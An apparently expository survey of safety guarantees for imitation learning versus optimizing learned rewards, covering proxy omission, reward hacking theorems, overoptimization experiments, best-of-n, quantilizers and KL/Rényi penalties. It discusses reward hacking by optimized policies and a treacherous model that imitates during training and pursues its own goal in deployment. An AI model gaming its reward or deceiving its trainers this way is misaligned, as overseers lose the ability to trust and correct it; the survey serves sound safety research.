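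Local generalization handles high stakes by assuming that a fatal junction never looks almost the same as a harmless one. Plaut and colleagues discuss an X-ray on which the cancer risk jumps once a spot exceeds 3 mm. They say a good description should place a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot far apart. The learner doesn't need the description itself, but it does need distances that reflect it, and defining those distances requires knowing where the danger lies.

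### Copying only part of a plan

In *Against mimicry*, Christiano describes the appeal of a copycat, which is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do," and explains why an imperfect copy lacks this property. In the example, a person stacks blocks successfully in 3 seconds on 95% of attempts, and the pile collapses on the other 5%. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail exactly as the person does.

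The person never stacks slowly, so a robot that always does is at total variation distance 1 from the person. A robot that always knocks over the pile is at distance 0.95. The KL divergence from robot to person is infinite for the slow robot and about 3 for the one that knocks over the pile. By both measures, the robot that fails every time is the closer copy.

This doesn't violate the event inequality, because a distance of 0.95 allows failures to rise from 5% to 100%. But as with the robot that can't reach the halfway point of a backflip, getting as close as possible to the demonstrator is the wrong aim. The same thing could happen in a dangerous task such as surgery. A robot that can make a surgeon's incisions but not close them could make each cut as the surgeon would and then leave the patient open, which the surgeon would not do. Asking for help avoids the problem only if the surgeon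 can take over, because the robot may be unable to carry out the surgeon's instructions. Christiano suggests maximizing some measure of success or a rater's score instead, which again relies on a reward.

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, Krueger (2019) worries about imitators that copy human planning. A flexible model trained on human decisions should learn something like the process that produced them, but probably not exactly. For example, a person might plan only a limited time ahead, while the model plans without limit and pursues its goal in ways no person would. Krueger is unsure how serious this problem is, and notes that the approximation might be good enough or that designers could restrict the model to prevent such planning.

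Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject this argument and five others. They argue that because no human has ever taken control of humanity, an imitator that did so would be an extremely poor copy and easy to tell from a person. They add that a learner has to fit all of its data. Human decisions visibly differ from those of an unlimited planner, and a model that plans like a human in most situations but without limits in a few would be needlessly complicated.

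This reply is persuasive for an accurate copy and for behavior that would show up in the data, but it doesn't establish a low rate for rare lapses. A copy that departs from human behavior in one episode in a million fits almost any dataset nearly as well as a perfect copy, and the additive bound doesn't rule out that all of those departures are catastrophic.

### Changed circumstances

The event inequality compares the imitator and the demonstrator in the same environment. If the roads were dry during training and are icy afterward, the demonstrator's crash rate and the imitator's error rate may both change, and the figures measured on dry roads do not bound either rate on ice.

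Cohen's post *Just Imitate Humans?* proposed a use of imitation that would change circumstances far more. Researchers would record how a household of people responds at a computer, learn the group's policy, freeze it and run many fast copies. Cohen asked whether enough copies could prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI. One commenter replied that people are reasonably benign when they have little power over others but often stop being so when they gain it. If so, even a perfect copy would be only as safe as those people would be with that much power, and recordings of them without it don't show how safe that is.

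The number of drives also matters, since a one-in-a-million crash rate leads to about ten crashes in ten million drives. Copies of one imitator share its errors, so they may all fail in the same situation, whereas different human drivers might not.

A harder case is a model that imitates well in training but behaves differently in deployment. In the version that Cohen and Hutter attribute to Hubinger and colleagues (2019), training produces a model with its own goal, which copies people accurately while training could still change it and pursues that goal afterward. Its training error could be zero, but the bounds would cover only situations like those in training.

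Cohen and Hutter give two reasons to doubt that imitation training would produce such a model. First, the model would need beliefs about a world that continues after its next training update, and these beliefs don't improve its predictions. Second, some part of the model must predict what a person would do. During training, the scheming part only approves those predictions, which a fixed "yes" could do just as well, so training should gradually remove the scheming part or repurpose it for something more useful. They acknowledge that this second argument depends on the network's design and isn't conclusive.

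The imitator that queries the demonstrator when its hypotheses disagree doesn't depend on how this argument is resolved. It has no separate deployment phase, so it still queries the demonstrator if a treacherous hypothesis starts to differ from the true one. But it has to keep both hypotheses under consideration. Christiano expects efficient training methods to behave more like a search for a single good hypothesis, which is then used alone. If that hypothesis is the treacherous one, there is no disagreement to trigger a query.

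## Why a small error in a learned reward gives no similar bound

A robot that can stack blocks only slowly would do better to maximize a rater's score than to copy a faster person. A learned reward makes this possible, and it can also let a learner outperform its demonstrator. But a learner that optimizes such a reward can lose almost everything, even when the reward's average error on its training data is tiny. An imitator's possible loss, by contrast, shrinks as its behavior gets closer to the demonstrator's.

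### Fitting a reward and then searching

Learning from a reward model has two stages. First, people compare or score examples of behavior, and an algorithm fits a reward function to their judgments. Then an optimizer searches for the policy with the highest predicted value, which is the expected total of the learned reward.

Write J for a policy's true value and Ĵ for its predicted value. Let E be the largest difference between the two, in either direction, over all the policies the search can reach, and suppose the demonstrator's policy is one of them. Then

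J(demonstrator) − J(chosen) = (J(demonstrator) − Ĵ(demonstrator)) + (Ĵ(demonstrator) − Ĵ(chosen)) + (Ĵ(chosen) − J(chosen)).

The middle bracket is at most zero because the optimizer chose the policy with the highest predicted value. The other two brackets are each at most E, so the regret is at most 2E. The regret can reach this limit with only two policies. If the demonstrator's true value is 90, another policy's is 80, and the learned reward predicts 85 for both, then E is 5 and an optimizer that chooses the other policy has a regret of 10.

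The same proof works with the best reachable policy in place of the demonstrator, so this bound also covers the demonstrator's shortfall, which imitation bounds leave out. On the example road, the ideal policy has a value of 98 and the demonstrator has a value of 90. An E of 1 guarantees a value of at least 96, compared with 90 for a perfect copy of the demonstrator. Once E exceeds 4, the guaranteed value falls below 90.

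### What the training error leaves out

Nobody can measure E directly, because it covers policies that nobody has run. Developers usually measure the average error on data like the training data, which can be far smaller than E.

Suppose a person makes one decision at a time. One action, which they take once in a million decisions, has a true reward of −1,000, and every other action has a reward of 1. A reward model scores the ordinary actions correctly but gives the rare one +2. Its average error on the person's actions is 1,002 divided by a million, or about 0.001. An optimizer that maximizes this score takes the rare action every time and loses about 1,000 per decision relative to the person. An imitator within total variation distance 0.001 of the person loses at most about 1 per decision, because the true rewards span a range of 1,001.

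Even a large dataset would probably not expose the mistake. There is a 90% chance that the rare action never appears in 100,000 recorded decisions, in which case the measured error is zero. Squaring the errors would give this one far more weight, but only if the rare action appeared in the data.

The size of the average error also doesn't determine the loss. If the reward model had scored the rare action 0.5 instead of 2, the average error would be almost the same, but the optimizer would not have chosen that action and would have lost nothing. An error does harm when it raises a bad action's score above those of the good ones. If the model overrates every action by the same amount, the ranking stays correct and the optimizer still picks the best action.

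The imitator has no more data on the rare action than the reward model does, but its probabilities have to sum to 1. It can therefore take the rare action often only by taking ordinary actions less often, which would raise its error on the recordings. A reward model can give the rare action any score without becoming less accurate on ordinary ones. The optimizer then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring action, even if that score is only slightly higher than the others.

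*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warned that a learned reward over many dimensions may be exploitable if it is pathologically high along just one of them. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two appear 49% of the time each, and the third appears 2% of the time. The reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious score. It tracks acceptability on ordinary outputs, but the third output gets the highest reward, mainly because of its spurious score.

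### What "no ceiling" means

An optimizer's loss, like an imitator's, still can't exceed the reward range R, which is 1,001 in the example.

The learned reward gives no limit on the optimizer's loss that is based on the demonstrator's behavior and shrinks with the reward's training error. If the demonstrator took the bad action once in a billion decisions instead of once in a million, the average error would fall to about 0.000001, but the optimizer would still lose about 1,000. Reducing the imitator's distance from the demonstrator by the same factor of 1,000 would lower the imitator's maximum loss from about 1 to about 0.001.

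The same difference applies to how often an event occurs. An imitator at distance 0.001 takes the bad action in at most about 0.1% of decisions, however bad the action is, while the optimizer takes it in all of them.

### Accuracy everywhere, or data everywhere the policy goes

Regret is bounded if the learned reward is within δ of the true reward for every action in every reachable state. Over H steps, each policy's predicted value is then off by at most Hδ, and the regret is at most 2Hδ. With 100 steps and a δ of 0.01, the regret is at most 2. This condition is difficult to meet because it also covers actions that no one has tried.

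Good coverage can also restore a guarantee, even if the learned reward is accurate only on average. Let δ now be the learned reward's average error per step on the demonstrator's data, and suppose that no policy in the search visits any state-action pair more than C times as often as the demonstrator does. The average error is then at most Cδ under any policy in the search and δ under the demonstrator, so the regret is at most (C + 1)Hδ.

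In the one-decision example, the optimizer always takes an action that the person takes once in a million decisions, so C is a million and the bound is about 1,002. The actual loss is about 1,001. If the search were limited to policies that take each action at most ten times as often as the person does, the bound would be 0.011. Keeping a policy close to the demonstrator's limits C in this way.

A pessimistic learner, which ranks policies by the lowest value that is plausible given the data, needs less coverage. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a 2023 result by Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao that a policy trained on the reward that best fits people's comparisons can fail, whereas a pessimistic version succeeds under a coverage condition. As long as the learner's estimate of a policy's value never exceeds the true value,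 the last bracket in the proof above cannot be positive, and the regret to the demonstrator is at most the amount by which the learner underestimates the demonstrator's value. Data on the demonstrator alone can make this amount small. In the example, a learner that knows rewards can be as low as −1,000 and has never seen the rare action would give it that score and avoid it. Finding reliable lower limits for a neural network's predictions is hard.

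### Rewards that leave something out

A learned reward can also be right about everything it measures but omit something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with L attributes, where people want more of each but limited resources force trade-offs. A robot receives a proxy for true utility that increases with some of the attributes and ignores at least one. The robot keeps changing the world to raise the proxy, which converges to the highest value that resources allow.

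They prove that this can drive true utility below any level u, under two conditions:

- For every u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among those with utility of at least u. Lowering an omitted attribute frees resources, and using them to increase a measured attribute raises the proxy score. Some feasible state therefore scores higher on the proxy than every state with utility of at least u, so a robot that keeps improving its score must end up with utility below u. The result holds for every proxy of this kind and any method of optimization. Without the compactness condition, the result fails for some proxies.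 The condition typically holds because of diminishing returns, where each further gain in an attribute adds less utility for the resources it uses.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommendation system. True utility is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four may add up to at most 100. The designers optimize ad revenue and engagement quality because those two are the easiest to measure. In the simulation, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting point. Optimizing any other pair gives the same result.

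With this constraint, however, the loss is limited. The best possible utility is 20, with every attribute at 5. If the robot optimizes the sum of only two attributes, it sets both to about 7.1 and the others to 0, for a utility of 14.1. It has no reason to push the others below 0, because the square of a negative number is positive, so negative values also use up resources.

Under a different constraint, utility can fall without limit. Suppose utility is the sum of four attributes, an attribute at level s uses 2^s units of resources, and there are 64 units in total. The best state has every attribute at 4, for a utility of 16. Optimizing a proxy that counts only two of the attributes raises their sum from 8 to just under 10, while the other two fall as far as they can. If they can't go below 0, utility ends at 9.9. If they can fall to −100, utility ends at about −190, and the extra fall raises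 the proxy by less than 0.1.

A reward model could easily have this kind of omission. If community well-being barely varies in the training data, a reward that leaves it out fits those data almost perfectly.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. If the robot can hold the omitted attributes fixed, a suitable proxy rises only when true utility does. People can also keep replacing the proxy with one based on the attributes that matter most at the time, provided the robot changes the world slowly and doesn't waste resources. In their model, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state, but it is hard to keep a robot from affecting attributes nobody has listed.

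### When optimizing a proxy can never hurt

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) show in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that a proxy must meet a strict condition to be safe to optimize with any method and to any degree. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. With an unhackable proxy, raising the predicted value never lowers the true value.

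Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot makes a fixed choice of rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which together have twice the true reward.

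Even the unhackable proxy fails if the robot can act at random, because it then ranks a worse policy above a better one. Cleaning the attic half the time has a predicted and true value of 0.5, while always cleaning the kitchen has a predicted value of 0 and a true value of 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. In one version of the argument, the two rewards agree on the best and worst policies, and the robot flips a weighted coin at the start to choose between those two. Changing the weight can give this mixture any value between the best and the worst. For any other policy, one mixture therefore matches its true value and one matches its proxy value. If these mixtures have different weights, a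 mixture halfway between them beats the policy on one reward and loses to it on the other, so the proxy is hackable. If the weights are the same for every policy's pair of mixtures, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't help, because the same theorem applies to them. With a finite list of policies that don't all behave alike, there is always a useful unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. This may be of little help to a designer who doesn't know the true reward, because they can't check which proxy it is.

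### Rewarding means as if they were ends

Reward models can also pick up errors from the way people judge behavior. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that people often prefer a situation for what it leads to. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy, and a reward model may then treat the vegetables as the goal.

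The example is a world with three states. The agent starts in a common state, where it receives no reward and is usually stuck for a long time. From there it can reach an intermediate state, where it receives a reward of −1 per step. The intermediate state leads to the goal, which gives a large reward M and returns the agent to the common state. The agent can also choose to stay in the common or the intermediate state.

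Let M be 100, and let each attempt to leave the common state succeed 1% of the time. A full cycle then takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Suppose a learned reward is correct except in the intermediate state, where it is 5 instead of −1. Under this learned reward, staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step, while the full cycle earns about 1.03. The optimizer therefore stays there forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible. On the states that the good policy visits, the learned reward's average error is only about 0.06 per step.

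The theorem covers learned rewards that mix the true reward with the long-run value of each state. However little weight long-run value gets, the policy that maximizes the mixture earns −1 per step if M is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave.

More data doesn't necessarily fix this. The standard way to fit a reward assumes that people judge a clip of behavior only by the reward earned during the clip. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also consider how promising the final state is, and that they compare single steps from the same starting state. With unlimited comparisons that link all the states, the fitted reward equals the long-run value of each state, apart from a constant. Optimizing it leads again to the worst result whenever M is only slightly more than 1.

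The theorem about slight mixing applies only to this small world. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever an agent can't often visit the most rewarding states but can often visit some promising states with low reward. They describe an earlier experiment on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent had to use a ladder on its way to a key. The agent also received learned reward for progress toward the key, and it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Human players move on from the ladder, so an agent that copied them well would have done the same.

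### Overoptimization in experiments

Measuring such failures requires a true reward to compare with the learned one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as the true reward in place of human judges. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of these labels to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by sampling n answers and keeping the one the proxy scored highest.

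The gold score rose at first and then fell as optimization continued. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. The change in gold score closely followed

- d(α − βd) when choosing the best of n answers, and
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. In the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance it is gone. The researchers chose this formula using n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

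Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score declined less. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. Above that number, more data helped. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in true reward mainly to answers that are unlike the training data. For example, longer answers may be better within the range that people compared, but the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond that range. Random noise alone doesn't explain the decline. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, half of any predicted improvement would be real, and the true reward would keep rising.

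Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues found one in 2026, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score reached during optimization, before the score began to decline, rose roughly in line with √log M, where M is now the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase it by only about 40%.

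In these experiments a falling gold score reveals the problem. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which the success rate and the rate of a harmful failure both rise. A robot has to open the middle one of several drawers, and a reward model called Robometer scores its performance from camera images. The researchers started from a policy trained by supervised learning and optimized it in simulation, using either Robometer's score or the simulator's record of whether the task was complete as the reward.

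| Policy | Opens the right drawer | Fails and opens a wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before optimization | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Optimized for Robometer's score | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| Optimized for actual completion | 31.1% | 15.7% |

The same policies behaved similarly on a physical robot. Optimizing for Robometer's score raised success from 10.8% to 17.5% of trials and wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2%.

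Robometer seemed accurate beforehand. On the initial policy's attempts, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure about 85% of the time. But when the failure was opening the wrong drawer, the figure was only 54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Unlike the one-in-a-million action, opening the wrong drawer was common in the data. The overall figure was still high because other failures were almost five times as common and much easier to recognize.

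Luo and colleagues attribute the result to how the outcomes score relative to each other. Opening the wrong drawer scores far above an attempt that achieves little, so optimization turns failed attempts into both successes and wrong-drawer failures. On a second task, stacking a cube, they used this reasoning to predict which of three arrangements would cause a similar problem. Stacks with the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% in the predicted arrangement and didn't increase in the other two.

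Language models show the older pattern as well. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions, using a cheap general-purpose language model to judge each answer against a written list of criteria. The reward was therefore not fitted to people's comparisons. A stronger judge also graded the model regularly on a separate benchmark. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score on the same benchmark kept rising, to 72%. If the cheap judge were simply too generous by a constant amount, the two scores would rise and fall together. In a similar experiment on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. Ignoring a random selection of the criteria at each training step reduced the decline but didn't prevent it.

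### How much the worst cases matter

One argument for learned rewards is that the theorems describe worst cases, while experiments show gains over imitation. The language models in Gao and colleagues' experiments had already learned from human demonstrations, and their gold scores rose well above that starting point before they fell. Stopping near the peak would have produced a better policy than imitation did. The robot that optimized Robometer's score also opened the right drawer more often than it had after supervised learning.

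The theorems leave open the possibility that optimizing an imperfect reward does no harm. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and say that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. Their definition takes into account even excellent policies with low proxy scores, which an optimizer would be unlikely to find. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot optimizes its proxy as far as possible, and in their example utility rises at first. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis of several patterns that can follow from an imperfect reward, including one in which the true reward never declines.

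This reply is right about average performance, so a learned reward is often worth optimizing, especially when the demonstrator is poor, but it doesn't supply the missing bound. To stop at the peak, a developer needs some measure of the true reward that the optimizer isn't exploiting. Yang and colleagues used a stronger judge for this, but only for periodic checks because it cost 20 times as much as the cheaper one. Gao and colleagues used their gold model, which was correct by definition.

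Testing the finished policy easily catches some failures. In the one-decision example, the optimizer takes the disastrous action every time, so a single trial would expose it. The drawer robot's problem is harder to notice because its success rate goes up, and the extra failures show up only if someone counts how often it opens the wrong drawer.

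## How much of the guarantee returns when optimization stays near the demonstrator

An optimizer that can choose any policy may take a disastrous action every time, even if the demonstrator takes it only once in a million decisions. Several methods optimize a learned reward but keep the policy near a reference policy, either the demonstrator or an imitator. How much protection this restores depends on how the method measures nearness. If it caps how many times more likely any action can become, a disastrous action that is rare under the reference policy stays rare. If it limits the KL divergence, as is usual for language models, even a small limit can let such an action become much more likely.

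### Choosing the best of n

Best-of-n sampling draws n candidates from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest learned reward.

Let P(E) be the probability that a single candidate belongs to some bad set E, and Q(E) the probability that the winner does. The winner can belong to E only if at least one of the n candidates does, so by the union bound

Q(E) ≤ n · P(E).

If costs are never negative, the winner's expected cost is also at most n times the reference policy's, because the winner's cost can't exceed the sum of all n candidates' costs. The proof doesn't use the learned reward, so the bound holds even if an adversary designed that reward.

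In the earlier crash example, the driver crashes once in a million drives and loses an average of 1 point per drive to crashes. A system that picks the best of ten drives sampled from the driver's policy crashes at most ten times in a million drives, so it loses at most 10 points per drive on average. The additive bound for an imitator allowed an average loss of about 95,000 points per drive.

The regret to the demonstrator is also bounded. Best-of-n takes no action more than n times as often as the demonstrator does, so the coverage bound for learned rewards applies with C = n. For a single decision, the regret is at most (n + 1)δ, where δ is the learned reward's average error on the demonstrator's actions. In the example of the rare action with a true reward of −1,000, the bound for best-of-ten is 0.011 per decision.

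The loss can actually grow with n. If ε is the root-mean-square error of the learned reward on the reference policy's answers, a similar argument limits the regret to (√n + 1)ε. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) constructs problems where best-of-n does worse than a policy the reference covers well, by a margin of about √n · ε, ignoring logarithms. Best-of-n misses good answers when n is too small, but raising n too far leads it to pick answers that the reward model overrates. In a test on GSM-8K, accuracy rose with n at first and then fell.

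### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a related method in 2016, called quantilization. It works as follows:

1. Rank the demonstrator's possible actions by learned reward.
2. Starting from the top, keep actions until they make up a fraction q of the demonstrator's probability.
3. Pick one of the kept actions at random, in the proportions in which the demonstrator would take them.

The method is pure imitation when q = 1, and it approaches always taking the highest-scoring action the demonstrator might take as q approaches zero. It divides the probability of each kept action by q, though it may keep only part of the last action's probability. No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely, and the expected value of any non-negative cost grows by at most the same factor. According to *New paper* (2015), a summary by MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, the expected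 cost is at most 10 times the demonstrator's for q = 0.1 and at most 100 times for q = 0.01.

Among all policies that respect this cap, the quantilizer has the highest expected learned reward, because it makes the top-ranked actions as likely as the cap allows before giving any probability to lower-ranked ones. Best-of-n is less efficient because it makes only the very best actions n times as likely and raises the probability of those slightly below them by less. If the demonstrator's scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten averages 1.54 standard deviations above the demonstrator's mean, and a 0.1-quantilizer averages about 1.75.

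Both methods keep these factors only if they select whole episodes. If a quantilizer with q = 0.5 chooses 20 actions separately, each choice can double the probability of a bad sequence, for a total factor of 2^20, or about a million. For example, if harm follows only when the driver takes the riskier of two equally common options 20 times in a row, the demonstrator causes it in about one in a million episodes. The quantilizer causes it every time if the learned reward favors the riskier option. MIRI also warns that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A language model can select whole episodes by writing ten complete answers and discarding nine. Since a car can't drive the same road ten times and keep the best drive, it would have to choose among planned drives, using predictions of how each would go.

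A bound on costs gives a bound on true reward only under a further assumption. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes the true reward as the learned reward plus an omitted part. If the omitted part is never positive, it is a cost and the 1/q bound applies to it. If it can be positive, benefits can offset costs in the demonstrator's average. Suppose the omitted part is worth 5 on 90% of the demonstrator's actions and −45 on the other 10%, so it averages zero. If the learned reward ranks that 10% highest, a 0.1-quantilizer always chooses from it and loses 45 per decision. Carey proves that when the omitted part has no limit in either direction and only its average under the demonstrator is known, exact imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee.

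Carey also tested quantilizers on three games with human demonstrations and misleading rewards. In Hopper, the aim was to keep a one-legged robot hopping forward, but the given reward was for leaning forward, and the reinforcement learner leaned forward and fell over. In all three games, quantilizers earned more true reward than full optimization. They clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theory gave a guarantee only for one of those two, a pinball game. The quantilizers were networks trained by behavior cloning on the top-scoring recordings, so a small q left them little training data. For example, the top 1% of the 901 Mountain Car recordings is only nine.

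### When the candidates come from an imitator

In practice, the candidates usually come from an imitator. If the imitator is at total variation distance d from the demonstrator, its probability of E is at most P(E) + d, and best-of-n then gives

Q(E) ≤ n · P(E) + n · d.

Selecting the best of n candidates multiplies both the demonstrator's crash rate and the learning error in the bound by n. With d = 0.001 and n = 10, the bound is about 10,000 crashes per million drives (1%), compared with 10 per million when the candidates come from the demonstrator. Selection also raises the tighter bound based on the Hellinger distance, from 121 crashes per million drives to 1,210.

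Whether selection pushes the rate toward this limit depends on how the reward model scores the imitator's mistakes. If it scores them low, best-of-n filters them out and does better than the imitator alone. But no demonstrator made some of these mistakes, so a reward model trained on demonstrators' behavior has little basis for scoring them. If it overrates one, best-of-n picks it almost every time it appears among the candidates.

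### What a KL budget allows

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train language models, maximizes the learned reward minus a penalty, which is a constant β times the KL divergence of the tuned policy from the reference policy. The divergence is the average of log(Q/P) over the tuned policy's actions, where Q and P are the probabilities that the tuned and reference policies assign to an action. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the tuned policy always takes an action that the reference takes once in a million decisions, the divergence is log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats.

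A budget of 10 nats is nearly enough for that. If the tuned policy takes the rare action with probability p and otherwise behaves like the reference, the divergence is

p · log(p / 0.000001) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p) / 0.999999).

The divergence reaches 10 nats when p is about 0.76, so a policy within that limit can take the rare action about 76% of the time. Choosing the best of 22,026 candidates also keeps the divergence within 10 nats, because no probability ratio exceeds 22,026, whose logarithm is 10. Yet it takes the rare action at most 2.2% of the time. The KL limit is much looser because it depends only on the logarithm of each ratio. Making an action a thousand times as likely adds 6.9 nats each time the policy takes it, and making it a million times as likely adds only twice as much.

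Very small KL budgets restore an additive guarantee. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to the square root of half the KL divergence, so a budget of 0.02 nats limits the distance to 0.1 and the regret to a tenth of the reward range. At 2 nats the limit on the distance is 1, which is the largest value it can take, so the inequality provides no guarantee.

### Heavy-tailed errors

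Even a tiny budget may not stop the learned reward from growing without limit. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for learned rewards whose distribution under the reference policy has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. Their construction picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of scores above it to c/t. Because those scores are all at least t, this adds roughly c or more to the average. The KL cost is about

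(c/t) · log(c / (t · P(score > t))),

which goes to zero as t increases if the tail is heavy.

Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, and take c = 10 and t = 1,000,000. The tuned policy produces such a score once in 100,000 answers, instead of once in 10^18. This raises the average learned reward by at least 10 with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the chance of a score above t were e^−t, the same change would require a divergence of about 10 nats.

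Only one answer in 100,000 has changed. If those answers are ordinary apart from their scores, the tuned policy has about the same true value as the reference, so the optimization has gained nothing but done no harm. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the true value has a light tail, its average can't rise much above the reference's at a tiny KL divergence. For harm to be unbounded, harm itself must have a heavy tail, so that one answer in 100,000 can be bad enough to dominate the average, and the learned reward must give those answers high scores. The same construction, applied to harm instead of scores, then shows that a tiny KL divergence doesn't prevent unbounded harm.

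Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then true value rises without limit as the penalty weight β goes to zero. The independence assumption is essential. Suppose the reward model is accurate on very good and very bad answers but noisy on mediocre ones. Selecting for very high scores then mostly finds mediocre answers that were overrated by chance, even though the errors are light-tailed and average to zero at every quality level. Kwa and colleagues suggest that dependence of this general kind explains why true reward fell in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments.

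The paper tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see whether heavy-tailed errors occur in practice. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and the larger model's scores on text from a chat model both looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed. The larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring text also found none that would raise the average score much at a small KL divergence. Using the best text it found in 1% of answers would add about 13 nats of divergence and raise the average score by only 0.026. These results make heavy-tailed errors unlikely in those two models, but they don't show that the errors are independent of quality.

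Clipping the reward to fixed upper and lower limits is one remedy, because a bounded reward can't have a heavy tail. The drawback, Kwa and colleagues note, is that a stock-trading agent with a clipped reward would no longer have an incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses.

### Penalizing large ratios more heavily

The Rényi divergence offers a range of measures between the KL divergence and a strict cap. For an order α above 1, it is

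log(average of (Q/P)^(α−1)) / (α − 1),

where the average is over the tuned policy's actions. As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. As α goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio, which is what a quantilizer limits. The table shows how often a policy can take the one-in-a-million action under the same budget for each measure.

| Budget in nats | KL divergence | Rényi divergence of order 2 | Cap on the largest ratio |
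|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 0.13% | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 41% | 1.2% | 0.015% |
| 10 | 76% | 15% | 2.2% |

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing KL with Rényi divergence. In the heavy-tailed example, the change with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats has a Rényi divergence of about 18 nats at order 2. They prove that, for many heavy-tailed distributions, a fixed limit on Rényi divergence bounds how much the average learned reward can rise. They also show that under best-of-n the learned reward rises at most like a power of log n in this setting.

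This theorem gives an upper bound on the learned reward, but a simpler inequality gives a lower bound on true value. If the true reward has standard deviation s under the reference policy, a budget of b nats of order-2 Rényi divergence limits the regret to the reference to s · √(e^b − 1). A budget of 0.1 nats allows a loss of about a third of a standard deviation, and 1 nat allows 1.3 standard deviations. The bound is weak when rare but enormous negative rewards make s large.

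Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Because ordinary reward models appear light-tailed, they made the tails heavier by raising the training scores to powers of up to 10 while keeping their order. They evaluated the results with a stronger reward model not used in training. With heavy-tailed training scores, the evaluation score rose and then collapsed under the KL penalty, but typically rose and leveled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10. They saw a similar contrast when they used a policy to search for meaningless token strings that a reward model scores highly.

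However, all the penalties had the same weight, and Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises. Higher orders therefore penalized the same change at least as much, so part of the benefit may have come simply from a stronger penalty. Comparing them with a heavier KL penalty would help separate the two explanations.

### Staying close to a copy

A KL penalty can also fail because the reference is a model of the trusted person instead of the person. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) note that KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose a demonstrator never insults anyone, and an imitator insults someone once in a thousand replies. The KL divergence from demonstrator to imitator, which log-loss training reduces, is only 0.001 nats. A tuned policy with a budget of 5 nats from the imitator can insult people in about 80%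 of its replies, and its divergence from the demonstrator is then infinite because the demonstrator never insults anyone.

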